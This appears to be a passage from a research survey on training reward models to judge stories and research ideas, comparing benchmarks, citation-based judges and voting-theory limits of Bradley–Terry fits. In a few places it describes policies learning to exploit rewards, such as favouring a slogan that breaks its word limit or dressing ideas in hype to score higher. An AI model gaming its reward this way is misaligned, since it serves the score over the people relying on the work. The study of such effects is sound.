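The researchers then trained a scalar reward model, StoryReward, on about 94,000 pairs. The version built on Qwen3-8B scored 75.0%, compared with 53.5% for the original language model. These scores aren't comparable with LitBench's, because picking the best of four stories is harder than picking the better of two. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds and the three losing stories are equally good, a model that finds the best of four 75% of the time would choose correctly between that story and one of the others about 90% of the time. On the same assumptions, GPT-4o's 66.3% corresponds to about 86%.

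Few of StoryReward's training pairs record what readers chose. In about 6,000 of them, people wrote both stories, and the winner was the one with more readers on the Chinese website Douban. In another 30,000 or so, the loser was a human story that a language model rewrote to make it worse, for example by changing the ending. In about 10,000, the winner was written by a language model that was given the human original, and the loser by one that wasn't. In the remaining half, language models wrote both stories, and the winner was either the one a larger model preferred or the one a larger model wrote.

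Xia and colleagues first trained a reward model on pairs of one human story and one machine-written story. It scored under 30%, probably because it had learned to recognise surface signs of human writing. The final version may still do this to some extent. The stories it chooses mix very short and very long sentences more than the right answers do, which suggests that it rewards irregular sentence length.

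StoryReward did well in a test with human labels. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and annotators ranked them. The annotators ranked StoryReward's choice below another reward model's in fewer than 30% of cases.

### Professional edits

The Writing Quality Reward Model, from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, learned from edits by professional writers, who removed things like clichés and needless explanation from paragraphs by language models. The researchers assumed that each edited version was better than the original. They trained the model on 1,000 such pairs and their quality scores, then tested it on 4,729 pairs from five datasets. They also tested Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and GPT-4o as a judge on those pairs.

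| Test pairs | Number | Writing Quality Reward Model | Pangram | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text and AI text | 1,120 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 7.5% |
| Long stories, some human and some AI | 144 | 80.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| AI paragraphs and experts' edits | 1,206 | 72.6% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Two human-written paragraphs | 300 | 67.3% | 47.3% | 47.7% |
| Chatbot answers with crowd votes | 1,959 | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% |
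| Average of the five | | 74.3% | 65.0% | 40.9% |

The first row raises the average considerably. Pangram doesn't measure quality, yet it reached 65.0% because the human text is always the right answer in that row. GPT-4o nearly always chose the AI text. The average gives each dataset equal weight; if every pair counts equally, the reward model's accuracy is 70.0%.

The fourth row is a better test of literary judgement, because detecting AI writing doesn't help. The reward model got 67.3% on it, and OpenAI's o1, with no special training, got 68.7%. The reward model did no better than chance on the crowd's votes.

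It also failed on StoryRMB, where Xia and colleagues measured 24.0%, about what random choice would give. This may be because professional editors judge writing by different criteria from the people and models that labelled StoryRMB. But length could explain the failure just as well, since this reward model was trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words and StoryRMB's stories average 3,000.

The researchers also tested the reward model with nine professional writers. A language model produced 20 edited versions of each draft, and the writers ranked the edit that the reward model scored highest against a random edit and the original draft. They agreed with the reward model on 66% of comparisons. A single writer agreed with it 55% of the time when its scores for two texts were within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, and 80% of the time when the scores were more than three points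 apart.

### Does it help to write out reasons?

WritingPreferenceBench seems to show that reward models judge writing better when they reason first. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba made a cleaner comparison by training scalar and generative reward models from the same language models. They tested the reward models on 500 pairs of story continuations labelled by professional screenwriters, choosing pairs that differed in qualities such as dialogue, pacing and plot coherence.

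| Test | Scalar | Generative, with written reasoning | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench (best of each) | 78% | 72% | 73% |
| WritingPreferenceBench (averages) | 52.7% | 64.6% | 53.9% |
| Screenwriters' pairs (best of each) | 54.1% | 68.3% | 62.0% |

Reasoning helped a lot on the screenwriters' pairs but hurt on LitBench. This may be partly because Fein and colleagues trained their LitBench reasoning models to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the Reddit votes only 70% of the time.

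Li and colleagues also began by training their model to imitate explanations, in this case from Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they kept an explanation only if Gemini agreed with the screenwriters whichever story it was shown first, which left about 1,400 of more than 4,000 pairs. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct verdicts, which raised accuracy from 63.1% to 68.3%. Reinforcement learning might also have raised accuracy on LitBench, but Fein and colleagues didn't try it.

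It's less clear why the scalar model did so badly on the screenwriters' pairs. A shortage of data is a plausible explanation, since LitBench's scalar model learned from almost 44,000 pairs based on real votes, and Li and colleagues had about a tenth as many human labels. Testing this would require training both kinds of model on increasing amounts of the same data.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, reached 80.7% on LitBench using two models. One writes criteria for the particular prompt, such as atmosphere for a ghost story, and the other uses them to pick the better text. Their score is slightly higher than the scalar model's 78%, but the criteria may not be the reason, because the judge also started from a newer language model. The 80.7% probably measures agreement with Reddit votes, although Wei and colleagues describe it as agreement with LLM judges. The scores they list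 for other models are the same as those Fein and colleagues reported for agreement with votes.

Even on WritingPreferenceBench, the type of reward model explains only part of the variation in accuracy. Two generative reward models, both with 7 billion parameters, scored 56.8% and 81.8% on the English pairs, a difference twice as large as the one between the average scores of scalar and generative models. Reasoning didn't reliably help the LLM judges. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English.

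### Why the results differ

The best-tested explanation is that models do better when they have trained on the kind of label used in the test. Training on Reddit votes raised Qwen3-8B from 68.8% to 80.7% on LitBench, and training on Xia and colleagues' story pairs raised it from 53.5% to 75.0% on StoryRMB. None of the models tested on WritingPreferenceBench had trained on its annotators' judgements, so we can't tell whether scalar models could learn those annotators' taste. Li and colleagues' result suggests that training isn't always enough, but it comes from one small dataset.

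Ying and colleagues prefer the explanation that reward models mostly learn to detect errors and have little basis for choosing between texts without them. They point out that reward models reach 95% accuracy on parts of RewardBench but fall almost to chance on the pairs in their own benchmark. But the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, and they didn't test the explanation directly by putting the errors back into the same texts and measuring how much accuracy rises. LitBench also provides some evidence against it. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that losing stories were often dry or confusing but didn't typically have grammatical errors, while winners often had a twist or a good joke. If the other pairs are similar, a model needs to detect more than errors to reach 78% accuracy.

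Who wrote the texts may also matter. People wrote all the stories in LitBench, while language models wrote everything in WritingPreferenceBench, and machine-written texts may be more alike and so harder to rank. The small margin in Fein and colleagues' test with crowd workers is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because both the readers and the stories were different.

The labels are also noisy. A vote total combines the reactions of many readers, while a WritingPreferenceBench label depends on three annotators. Cao and colleagues' data, described earlier, imply that one person's rating of creativity is quite unreliable. Even a perfect model of average taste would therefore disagree with some of these labels. How good 78% or 62% is depends on how often a careful human reader agrees with the same labels.

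Finally, the labels measure different things. LitBench measures popularity on one forum, which depends partly on social motives for voting. WritingPreferenceBench measures how well a text meets a written standard, and the Writing Quality Reward Model measures whether a text has the faults that editors remove from AI prose. A strange, original story could score well on one of these measures and badly on the others, so it is risky to quote any of these accuracies as a measure of a model's ability to judge creativity.

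### Training a writer

Li and colleagues used their generative reward model to train a story-writing model with 72 billion parameters. The model had already read a large amount of fiction and practised on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. For each prompt, it wrote several continuations of a story, and the researchers picked one at random as a reference. The reward model compared each of the others with it, giving +1 to those it preferred and −1 to the rest. Human annotators then compared the trained model's stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts:

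| Compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning with a scalar reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The second comparison also changes the training algorithm, which the researchers had adjusted to learn more from confident mistakes and hesitant successes. When they kept that adjustment and changed only the reward model, annotators preferred the writer trained with the generative reward model 62.7% of the time. In this case the more accurate reward model produced the better writer, but the scalar model it was compared with was only 54.1% accurate, slightly better than chance.

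It isn't clear how much of the generative model's preference data came from people. The paper's main text describes more than 4,000 pairs labelled by screenwriters, plus pairs on which several language models agreed. An appendix instead attributes the preference data to language models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. People labelled the 500 test pairs and judged the finished stories, so those results don't depend on which description is right.

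UniCreative gave language models a larger role, both in the reward and elsewhere. Wei and colleagues trained their reward model on LitBench's pairs and about 6,000 examples of short Chinese greetings. A policy based on Qwen3-8B wrote six responses to each prompt. A response earned 2 points if the reward model preferred it to another response from the group and lost 2 if not. It could also lose 5 points for planning when the task was short or not planning when it was long, and up to 5 more for being the wrong length. Either penalty could exceed the 4-point difference between winning and losing, so part of any improvement may come from following the rules on planning and length.

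The policy's average score on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing tasks, rose from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100, above the 78.5 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In literature and art, the most relevant of the benchmark's six areas, it rose from 73.7 to 80.8. However, a language model trained as a critic gives these scores, using criteria that it writes for each task, much as the reward model did in training. The researchers also used WritingBench's method to generate some of the training prompts. The gain therefore shows that training with one automated judge raised the scores given by another, and human readers would have to assess whether the writing is better. The share of greetings rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%.

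Scalar reward models can also be used to improve a language model's writing if they are trained on enough data. Liao, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent (*RLMR*, 2025) trained one on 200,000 pairs of texts in which people had picked the better text. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with this as the only reward raised its WritingBench score, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, from 6.14 to 7.05 out of 10. But the model's accuracy on IFEval, which tests how well models follow checkable instructions such as word limits, fell from 83.4% to 80.4%.

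In one example from Liao and colleagues, the prompt asks for an advertising slogan of at most 15 words that starts with a given letter. A slogan that breaks these rules scores 9.0 and one that follows them scores 8.9, so training favours the first. They added a second model to check the constraints, and lowered the reward of any response that broke one to below the average for its group. The writing score then rose to 7.93 and IFEval accuracy to 86.7%, and experts preferred the resulting model's writing in 72.75% of comparisons.

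## Can a reward model learn to judge research ideas and insight?

A story can be judged only by what readers think of it, but a research idea can eventually be judged by whether its experiments work and whether other researchers build on it. This can take years, which is far too long for reinforcement learning, so researchers have trained models to predict substitutes, such as how often other papers will cite the work or what an expert thinks of the proposal. These substitutes define a good idea differently, so a model can get better at predicting one without getting much better at predicting the others.

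### Citations

Tong and colleagues used citations, which scientists already produce in huge numbers. They took 2.1 million papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post their work, and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They treated the paper with more citations as the preferred one if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

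They used the pairs to train Scientific Judge, a generative reward model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers and predicts which has more citations. On 1,000 new pairs, the version with 30 billion parameters was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. An answer counted as right only if the model picked the correct paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. But the test pairs were clearer than many of the training pairs, since the more cited paper led by at least 32 citations and had at least twice as many as the other.

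GPT-5.4, a general model with no training on these pairs, scored 81.6%. It did better than Scientific Judge in computer science and worse in mathematics and physics. So training on citations brought a fairly small model up to roughly the level of a much stronger one.

Tong and colleagues also tested the judge on other papers and other labels:

| What decided the winner | Pairs | Before training | After training |
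|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology papers from another site | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The training data ended in 2024, so the result for 2025 shows that the judge can handle later papers. Some of those papers were published after the release of the Qwen model it started from, so they can't have been in that model's training data. On 194 pairs of these papers, accuracy still rose from 69.6% to 81.4%.

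Transfer between fields was weaker. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics, while the version trained on all fields reached 81.2%. In biology, which neither version was trained on, the all-fields version judged nine more pairs correctly than before training.

### Insight or popularity?

Papers get cited for many reasons besides the quality of their ideas. A widely used dataset may earn its paper many citations without containing a new idea, and a mediocre paper on a fashionable topic can get more citations than a brilliant one on a topic that few people study. The author's fame helps too. Scientific Judge isn't given authors' names, but it might recognise the kind of work that famous groups do.

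To check this, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs in which both papers had the same computer science professor as an author and came from the same subfield and the same three months. They also used embeddings to build 245 pairs of papers on similar topics. Training raised the accuracy of judges with 4 and 30 billion parameters by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these two sets, compared with 19.2 and 13.0 points respectively on the main test. So famous authors and popular broad topics may explain some of what the judges learned, but not all of it.

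The controls don't rule out usefulness or narrower fashions as explanations. Two papers can be fairly similar while only one concerns the version of the problem that is popular that year. The judge also predicted attention in news and social media slightly better than it predicted citations. This suggests that popularity plays a part, although the attention test was easier because the gaps were very large.

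The conference scores are better evidence that the judge recognises quality, because reviewers are supposed to assess a paper on its merits. But this test used only papers that scored in the top or bottom tenth for their year and on which confident reviewers agreed. The typical gap in scores was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The judge can evidently tell very strong submissions from very weak ones, which is much easier than choosing between two competent papers.

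Its reasoning also seems to predict how much a paper will be used. In one example, it correctly picks a paper about an optimisation algorithm over one about generating training data, reasoning that such algorithms stay useful for longer. It also considers "citation momentum". A paper could do well on these criteria without containing an insight. A more direct test would use pairs of papers with equal citations in which experts find one more insightful, but Tong and colleagues didn't try this.

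Another option is to change the label from citations to journal acceptance. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models to predict which journals accepted a paper. They argue that citations arrive late and partly reflect the journal's prestige, and that acceptance decisions avoid both problems. However, acceptance decisions reflect the judgement of a few editors and reviewers rather than a whole field, and the study tested this approach only in the social sciences.

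### Training a model to propose citable ideas

Tong and colleagues then used the smaller Scientific Judge to train a policy called Scientific Thinker. The policy read the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and wrote eight titles and abstracts for possible follow-up work. Scientific Judge compared these ideas in a tournament, and the results determined their rewards.

Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) then voted on whether the trained or the untrained policy had the better idea. The larger trained policy won 81.5% of these votes, and 83.0% when the starting papers came from after the training period.

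Most of this gain didn't depend on citation data. When the researchers used an ordinary Qwen model that hadn't been trained on citations as the judge, the policy won 73.0% of votes against the untrained one. Training the judge on citations added 8.5 points, or 12.5 points on the later papers. Presumably even an ordinary judge rewards clearer and more ambitious abstracts.

Like the reward model, the three voting models predicted which "paper" would have more citations. They do this with 84.4% accuracy for real papers. But Scientific Thinker writes abstracts for research that nobody has done, and the votes can't show whether the research would work. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest carrying out some of the ideas.

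### Predicting the next paper's insight

In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to reward insight itself, which they define as a short description of a paper's main advance. A language model read about 17,800 papers. For each one, it picked two earlier papers whose ideas the paper combined and described the combination. The policy then had to predict the later paper's insight from summaries of the two earlier papers.

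Their example is AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go. One earlier paper shows that neural networks can learn to predict promising moves, and another shows that a system can improve by playing against itself. The insight is to combine the two. An LLM judge scores the predicted insight from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real one, and this score is the reward. The method resembles ROUGE, an older measure for summaries, but compares meanings instead of words.

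The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model, GIANTS-4B, on 10,335 papers about language technology from before July 2023. They tested it on 7,504 later papers from eight broad fields, including economics and physics. Its similarity scores were 35% higher than those of Gemini 3 Pro, which did no better than the small model before training. Directly training a model to imitate the real insights helped only slightly.

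Two doctoral students in computer science rated a small subset of 60 predictions, and the judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with their average ratings. GIANTS-4B's predictions came closer to the real insight than the untrained model's in about 90% of comparisons, according to the students' ratings.

A large part of what makes an insight hard to find is noticing that those two papers belong together, and the task gives the policy that pairing. Memory may also help the policy. The test papers came after the training papers, but the underlying Qwen model dates from 2025, and its pretraining data could include many of them.

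The reward also treats the published insight as the right answer, so a policy that produces a different and better way to combine the two papers gets a low score. Comparing against a published insight makes it harder to raise the score with impressive prose, but it defines insight by what researchers have already done. Citations also affect which insight is used, because when several later papers built on the same pair, He-Yueya and colleagues kept the most cited one.

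Scientific Judge picked GIANTS-4B's ideas over the untrained model's in 68% of comparisons, so the two definitions of a good idea overlap. But they are far from identical, since the small version of Scientific Thinker, whose training rewarded citable ideas, did much worse than GIANTS-4B at predicting insights, even when it saw both earlier papers.

### Ratings by thousands of scientists

A scientist who has just written a paper knows better than almost anyone which ideas about its subject would be new. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, contacted scientists about 121,640 of their recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They had a language model extract the puzzle and background from each paper, and discarded text that revealed the scientists' own hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses to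 solve the puzzles.

Each author received five of these hypotheses and rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true each one was, and how willing they were to pursue it. 6,749 scientists took part. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people.

They turned the ratings into preference pairs, each comparing two hypotheses rated by the same person. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the pairs, using a Bradley–Terry loss with a margin for larger differences in rating. They used only the four neighbouring pairs from each scientist's ranking of five. When they added the pairs implied by these four, the model reached about 90% accuracy on its training data but less than 60% on new data.

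| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained and tested on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Reward model trained and tested on social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Three leading general reward models | 47–51% | 50–53% | 51–55% |
| LLM judges rating each hypothesis separately | 30–43% | 36–41% | 43–55% |
| LLM judges comparing two hypotheses | 53–61% | 56–59% | 60–61% |

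General reward models, which have learned what people like in a chatbot, judged novelty no better than chance. Automatic measures based on word overlap, embeddings and perplexity were also near chance. LLM judges did worst when they rated hypotheses one at a time, because they gave nearly all of them similar, fairly high ratings, so they often failed to pick a winner.

The LLM judges improved a lot when they compared hypotheses directly. OpenAI's o4-mini, with web search, reached 61% on novelty. A single reward model trained on all the fields reached 62% to 63%, so its advantage over the best LLM judge was small. But the LLM judges' choices changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

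The biology model had much more to learn from, since 68% of the papers came from biology and only 9% from social science. Its better results therefore don't show that novelty is easier to recognise in biology than in social science.

### Does the model beat the experts?

Bao and colleagues report that their reward models exceed the agreement between human reviewers, which they put at 61.0%. They calculated this figure from 26,731 conference submissions by taking pairs of papers from the same conference and checking how often two reviewers preferred the same one.

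Those reviewers judged full papers, while the scientists in the survey rated short hypotheses about their own subject. Each scientist's five hypotheses were also chosen to be as distinct as possible, which may have made them easier to rank than two conference papers. Comparing the model with experts would require a second expert to rate the same hypotheses. We don't know how often that expert would agree with the author; it could be 61% of the time or 75%.

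A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, even on the same data, without being a better judge of novelty. Suppose each expert independently sides with the majority view 75% of the time. Two experts then agree on 62.5% of pairs, while a model that always gives the majority view agrees with each of them on 75%. The model predicts an expert's view better than another expert does, but it may share all their mistakes about what is new.

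The scientists rated a hypothesis as less novel the more it resembled the hypotheses in their own paper. This makes sense, but it means their novelty ratings partly measured how different a hypothesis was from their own ideas.

### What scientists want to pursue

Scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended more on its rating for probability than on its rating for novelty. With the other ratings equal, an extra point for probability raised willingness by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

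Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue any of the hypotheses, although they didn't rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. A developer who asked scientists "Would you work on this?" and used the answers as a reward would therefore train a policy to suggest safe and familiar projects. This reward might suit a laboratory with expensive experiments, but it's a poor way to encourage originality.

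The choice of hypotheses also limits the reward model. Scientists occasionally hypothesize that an expected effect doesn't exist, which can be very informative if they are right. The authors did this in 0.8% of papers, and every language model did it less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed such a hypothesis, none of the models did. The reward model was trained only on hypotheses written by language models, so it had almost no examples of how scientists judge this kind.

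### One researcher's taste

Good researchers disagree about what is worth doing, and a reward model trained on all of them learns something like an average. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate reward model for each person. They collected 400 requests for research ideas from users of an online tool and had language models write five ideas for each. Two PhD researchers rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2. Three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) also scored them as "LLM researchers".

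All five reward models started from the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each learned to reproduce one rater's scores and that rater's ranking of the ideas for a request. Gu and colleagues then tested every model on every rater's choices. In the table, each row is the rater whose choices the models predicted, and each column is the rater whose scores the model learned from.

| Choices by | Terra's model | Gemini's model | Haiku's model | PhD 1's model | PhD 2's model |
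|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 77.4% | 76.0% | 76.8% | 67.3% | 59.9% |
| Gemini | 83.6% | 91.9% | 91.3% | 71.1% | 60.3% |
| Haiku | 82.7% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| PhD 1 | 67.1% | 60.5% | 54.4% | 76.6% | 74.7% |
| PhD 2 | 62.0% | 53.0% | 45.8% | 74.6% | 80.0% |

The matched model is the most accurate in every row, but often by a small margin. PhD 2's model predicted PhD 1's choices almost as well as PhD 1's own model did, so most of what the models learned about these two people was taste they shared. Gu and colleagues also used the test requests to decide when to stop training each model, which gives the matched models a slight advantage. Some of the gaps are less than one percentage point and could easily come from this advantage.

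The difference between people and language models is much larger. The model trained on Haiku's scores predicted PhD 2's choices less accurately than chance. The set-up may explain part of this, because the models trained on LLM scores were also given a literature review and the others weren't. Still, a developer who wants to please a particular researcher evidently shouldn't use a general LLM judge as a substitute for that person.

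### Removing the sales pitch

Gu and colleagues used each reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter policy to propose ideas. They worried that the policy would learn to make its ideas sound better instead of improving them, so they had another language model rewrite each idea in plain language before the reward model scored it. This second model was told to remove hype and unjustified certainty, such as claims to be "revolutionary", and to leave the scientific content alone. The policy's reward was the rewritten version's score, so persuasive wording should not have increased it.

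This depends on the rewriter being able to separate content from presentation. If it fixes a vague idea, the policy is rewarded for the rewriter's improvement. Gu and colleagues say this still needs checking.

A separate LLM judge subtracted up to one point for each of five weaknesses, such as repackaging existing work or reporting results that nobody had obtained. The policy also lost points for bad formatting and excessive length. The taste score for the human researchers was meant to run from −2 to 2, so the quality penalties could outweigh it.

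The researchers removed these parts one at a time from the policy trained for Terra, and asked Terra to compare the resulting ideas with those of the full version:

| Part removed | Full version won | Full version lost |
|---|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 | 7 |
| Reward model for Terra's taste | 51 | 25 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 | 31 |

Terra's own taste model mattered less than the general quality checks. Without those checks, the policy produced ideas that Terra nearly always rejected, even though it was training on a model of Terra's preferences. The benefit of neutral rewriting is uncertain, because chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as 45 to 31 more than one time in ten. Terra also wasn't blind to style when judging either policy, so the comparison doesn't show directly how much the rewriting improved the ideas themselves.

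The test with people was very small. Each PhD researcher compared ideas from their own policy with ideas from GPT-4.1, a general model from 2025, without knowing which was which. Out of 30 pairs each, PhD 1 chose the policy's idea 19 times and PhD 2 chose it 17 times. Random choices would favor the policy at least 19 times in about one test in ten, and at least 17 times in about three in ten. Even the combined 36 of 60 isn't strong evidence that the policies were better.

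These comparisons also can't show whether personal training helped, because neither researcher judged the policy trained for the other. The three LLM researchers did make that comparison, and chose their own policy's ideas more often in every case. The effect might be smaller for the two people, because their reward models were so similar.

### When people carry out the ideas

All these rewards apply to ideas that nobody has carried out yet. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested what happens when researchers carry such ideas out. In an earlier study, experts had judged ideas from a language model more novel than ideas from human researchers. The new study recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one of those ideas, 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from people. They spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and wrote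 a short paper about the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

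The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before anyone tried them, and lower afterwards. With only 43 projects, the final difference between human and AI ideas could be due to chance. But the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores, and that difference was statistically significant for all four measures.

Before the experiments, reviewers had to partly guess how effective an idea would be. They often wrote that an idea would be exciting if it worked, and after the experiments they could see that it hadn't. They also noticed missing comparisons, weak measurements and high computing requirements, which they had rarely mentioned when reading the proposals.

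The drop in novelty is odder, since running an experiment doesn't change what other people had already published. Perhaps a full paper makes it easier to see that an idea is a small variation on existing work. The definition of novelty also included whether the work "brings fresh insights", and a method that fails for no clear reason may bring few.

The people carrying out the ideas don't seem to have caused the drop. They changed details such as datasets but kept the proposed methods, and reviewers rated the quality of their code the same for both groups. Six of the AI ideas included a study with human judges that was skipped because it would have cost too much. Excluding those six ideas didn't change the conclusion.

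Novelty scores for individual ideas before and after the experiments were almost uncorrelated (−0.02 for AI ideas and −0.08 for human ones). Some of this is surely noise, because different reviewers gave the two scores and there were few ideas. But noise in individual scores doesn't explain why the average score fell so much further for AI ideas than for human ones.

This is a problem for reward models that score proposals. Experts had overrated the AI ideas at the proposal stage, so a reward model trained on their judgements would learn to overrate them too. The evidence comes from one system built on a 2024 model, and all the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, so results may differ for newer systems or other fields.

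Si and colleagues suggest training reward models on the results of past experiments, with labels that record whether each method worked. Such a model could help a policy avoid ideas that look attractive but fail. Novelty and insight would still need a separate source of judgement, because many methods that work well are neither new nor interesting.

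## Whose judgement does the reward encode?

An experiment can show that a research idea doesn't work, but no such test can show that a story is bad, and readers may never agree on how good it is. A scalar reward model still has to give the story one score. Fitting that score to many people's choices is a form of voting, and the voting rule affects which stories get the highest scores.

### Sixty mild preferences and forty strong ones

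Suppose 100 judges compare a conventional story with an experimental one. Sixty value the conventional story at 1.0 and the experimental one at 0.9. The other forty value the conventional story at 0 and the experimental one at 1.0. If each judge chooses the story they value more, the conventional story wins 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula scores it 0.41 higher. But its average value is 0.60, compared with 0.94 for the experimental story.

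Training makes this worse. If the reference model is equally likely to write either story and the KL penalty's β is 0.1, the best policy writes the conventional story 98% of the time.

The choices don't record how strongly each judge preferred a story. If the forty judges had valued the conventional story at 0.9, it would have had the higher average, but they would have voted the same way, so the votes alone can't show which story has the higher average. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank items by their average value.

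Real judges don't always make the same choice between two stories, and this inconsistency reveals some of the missing information. Suppose each judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with these values as scores. The sixty then choose almost at random, the forty are more decisive, and the experimental story wins 58% of the time. But if all the judges were twenty times as sensitive to the same differences, the conventional story would win 53% of the time. The winner therefore depends partly on how consistently people act on slight preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (2026) reports that the standard fit can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

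Average value isn't obviously a better goal, because it assumes that a value of 1.0 means the same for one person as for another. It also gives the most influence to people with the most extreme feelings, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. But a developer who uses comparisons has chosen something closer to majority rule instead, perhaps without realising it.

### The Borda count

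When there are more than two items and developers draw the pairs uniformly at random, the fitted scores rank items by their average win rate against the others, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove. This is called the Borda count, after an eighteenth-century voting system that gives a candidate a point from each voter for every rival ranked lower.

The reward model fits the judgements best when each item's average predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. Every item faces the same set of rivals, so a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. An item that wins more often must therefore have a higher score.

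This ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's disagreement about each item is independent and has the same distribution, as it would if everyone shared one opinion and made random errors. In the example above, the two rankings differ because the judges nearly agree about the value of the experimental story but disagree widely about the conventional one.

The Borda count can also favour an item that nobody loves. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of reader and three lengths of summary:

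| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Win rate if readers waver (Bradley–Terry) | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Win rate if readers always pick what they value more | 42% | 67% | 42% |

The medium summary has the lowest average value and the highest win rate. Its lead grows from tiny to large as readers' choices become more consistent. A story that most readers find acceptable could beat two bolder ones in the same way.

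Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. The researchers estimated how much each of three political groups valued each answer. The answer that won the Borda count was only the second or third choice of every group, while the answer with the highest average value was the one Republicans liked best. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons also changed the Borda winner.

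That sensitivity matters because developers rarely draw pairs uniformly. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied comparisons between possible outcomes of a robot's push, most of them drawn from a model's own predictions. The best-fitting order differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 situations. The theorem is therefore a guide to what the fit rewards, but the actual order also depends on which texts the judges saw.

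The reward also depends on who the judges are. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, with mostly well-off users. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Low-income students may then miss information they need to afford college, while the majority save only a little time. The researchers use the term "hidden context" for any fact that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as a user's income. When people judge fiction, hidden context would include everything they have read.

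### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose three judges rank three stories as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | B | C |
| Judge 2 | B | C | A |
| Judge 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each judge's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the discovery of this problem to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. The Marquis de Condorcet later formalised it.

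Each story wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three have an average win rate of 50%. By the Borda result, the fit gives them equal scores. The reward model therefore predicts an even split for every pair, although the true split is always two to one. The scores would be the same if everyone thought the three stories equally good.

One response is to give up on scores. Nash learning from human feedback, which Raheja and Pochhi describe, looks for a policy whose outputs people prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time. With the three stories above, that policy produces each one a third of the time. This handles cycles, but it is still majority rule, so in the first example the policy would always produce the conventional story.

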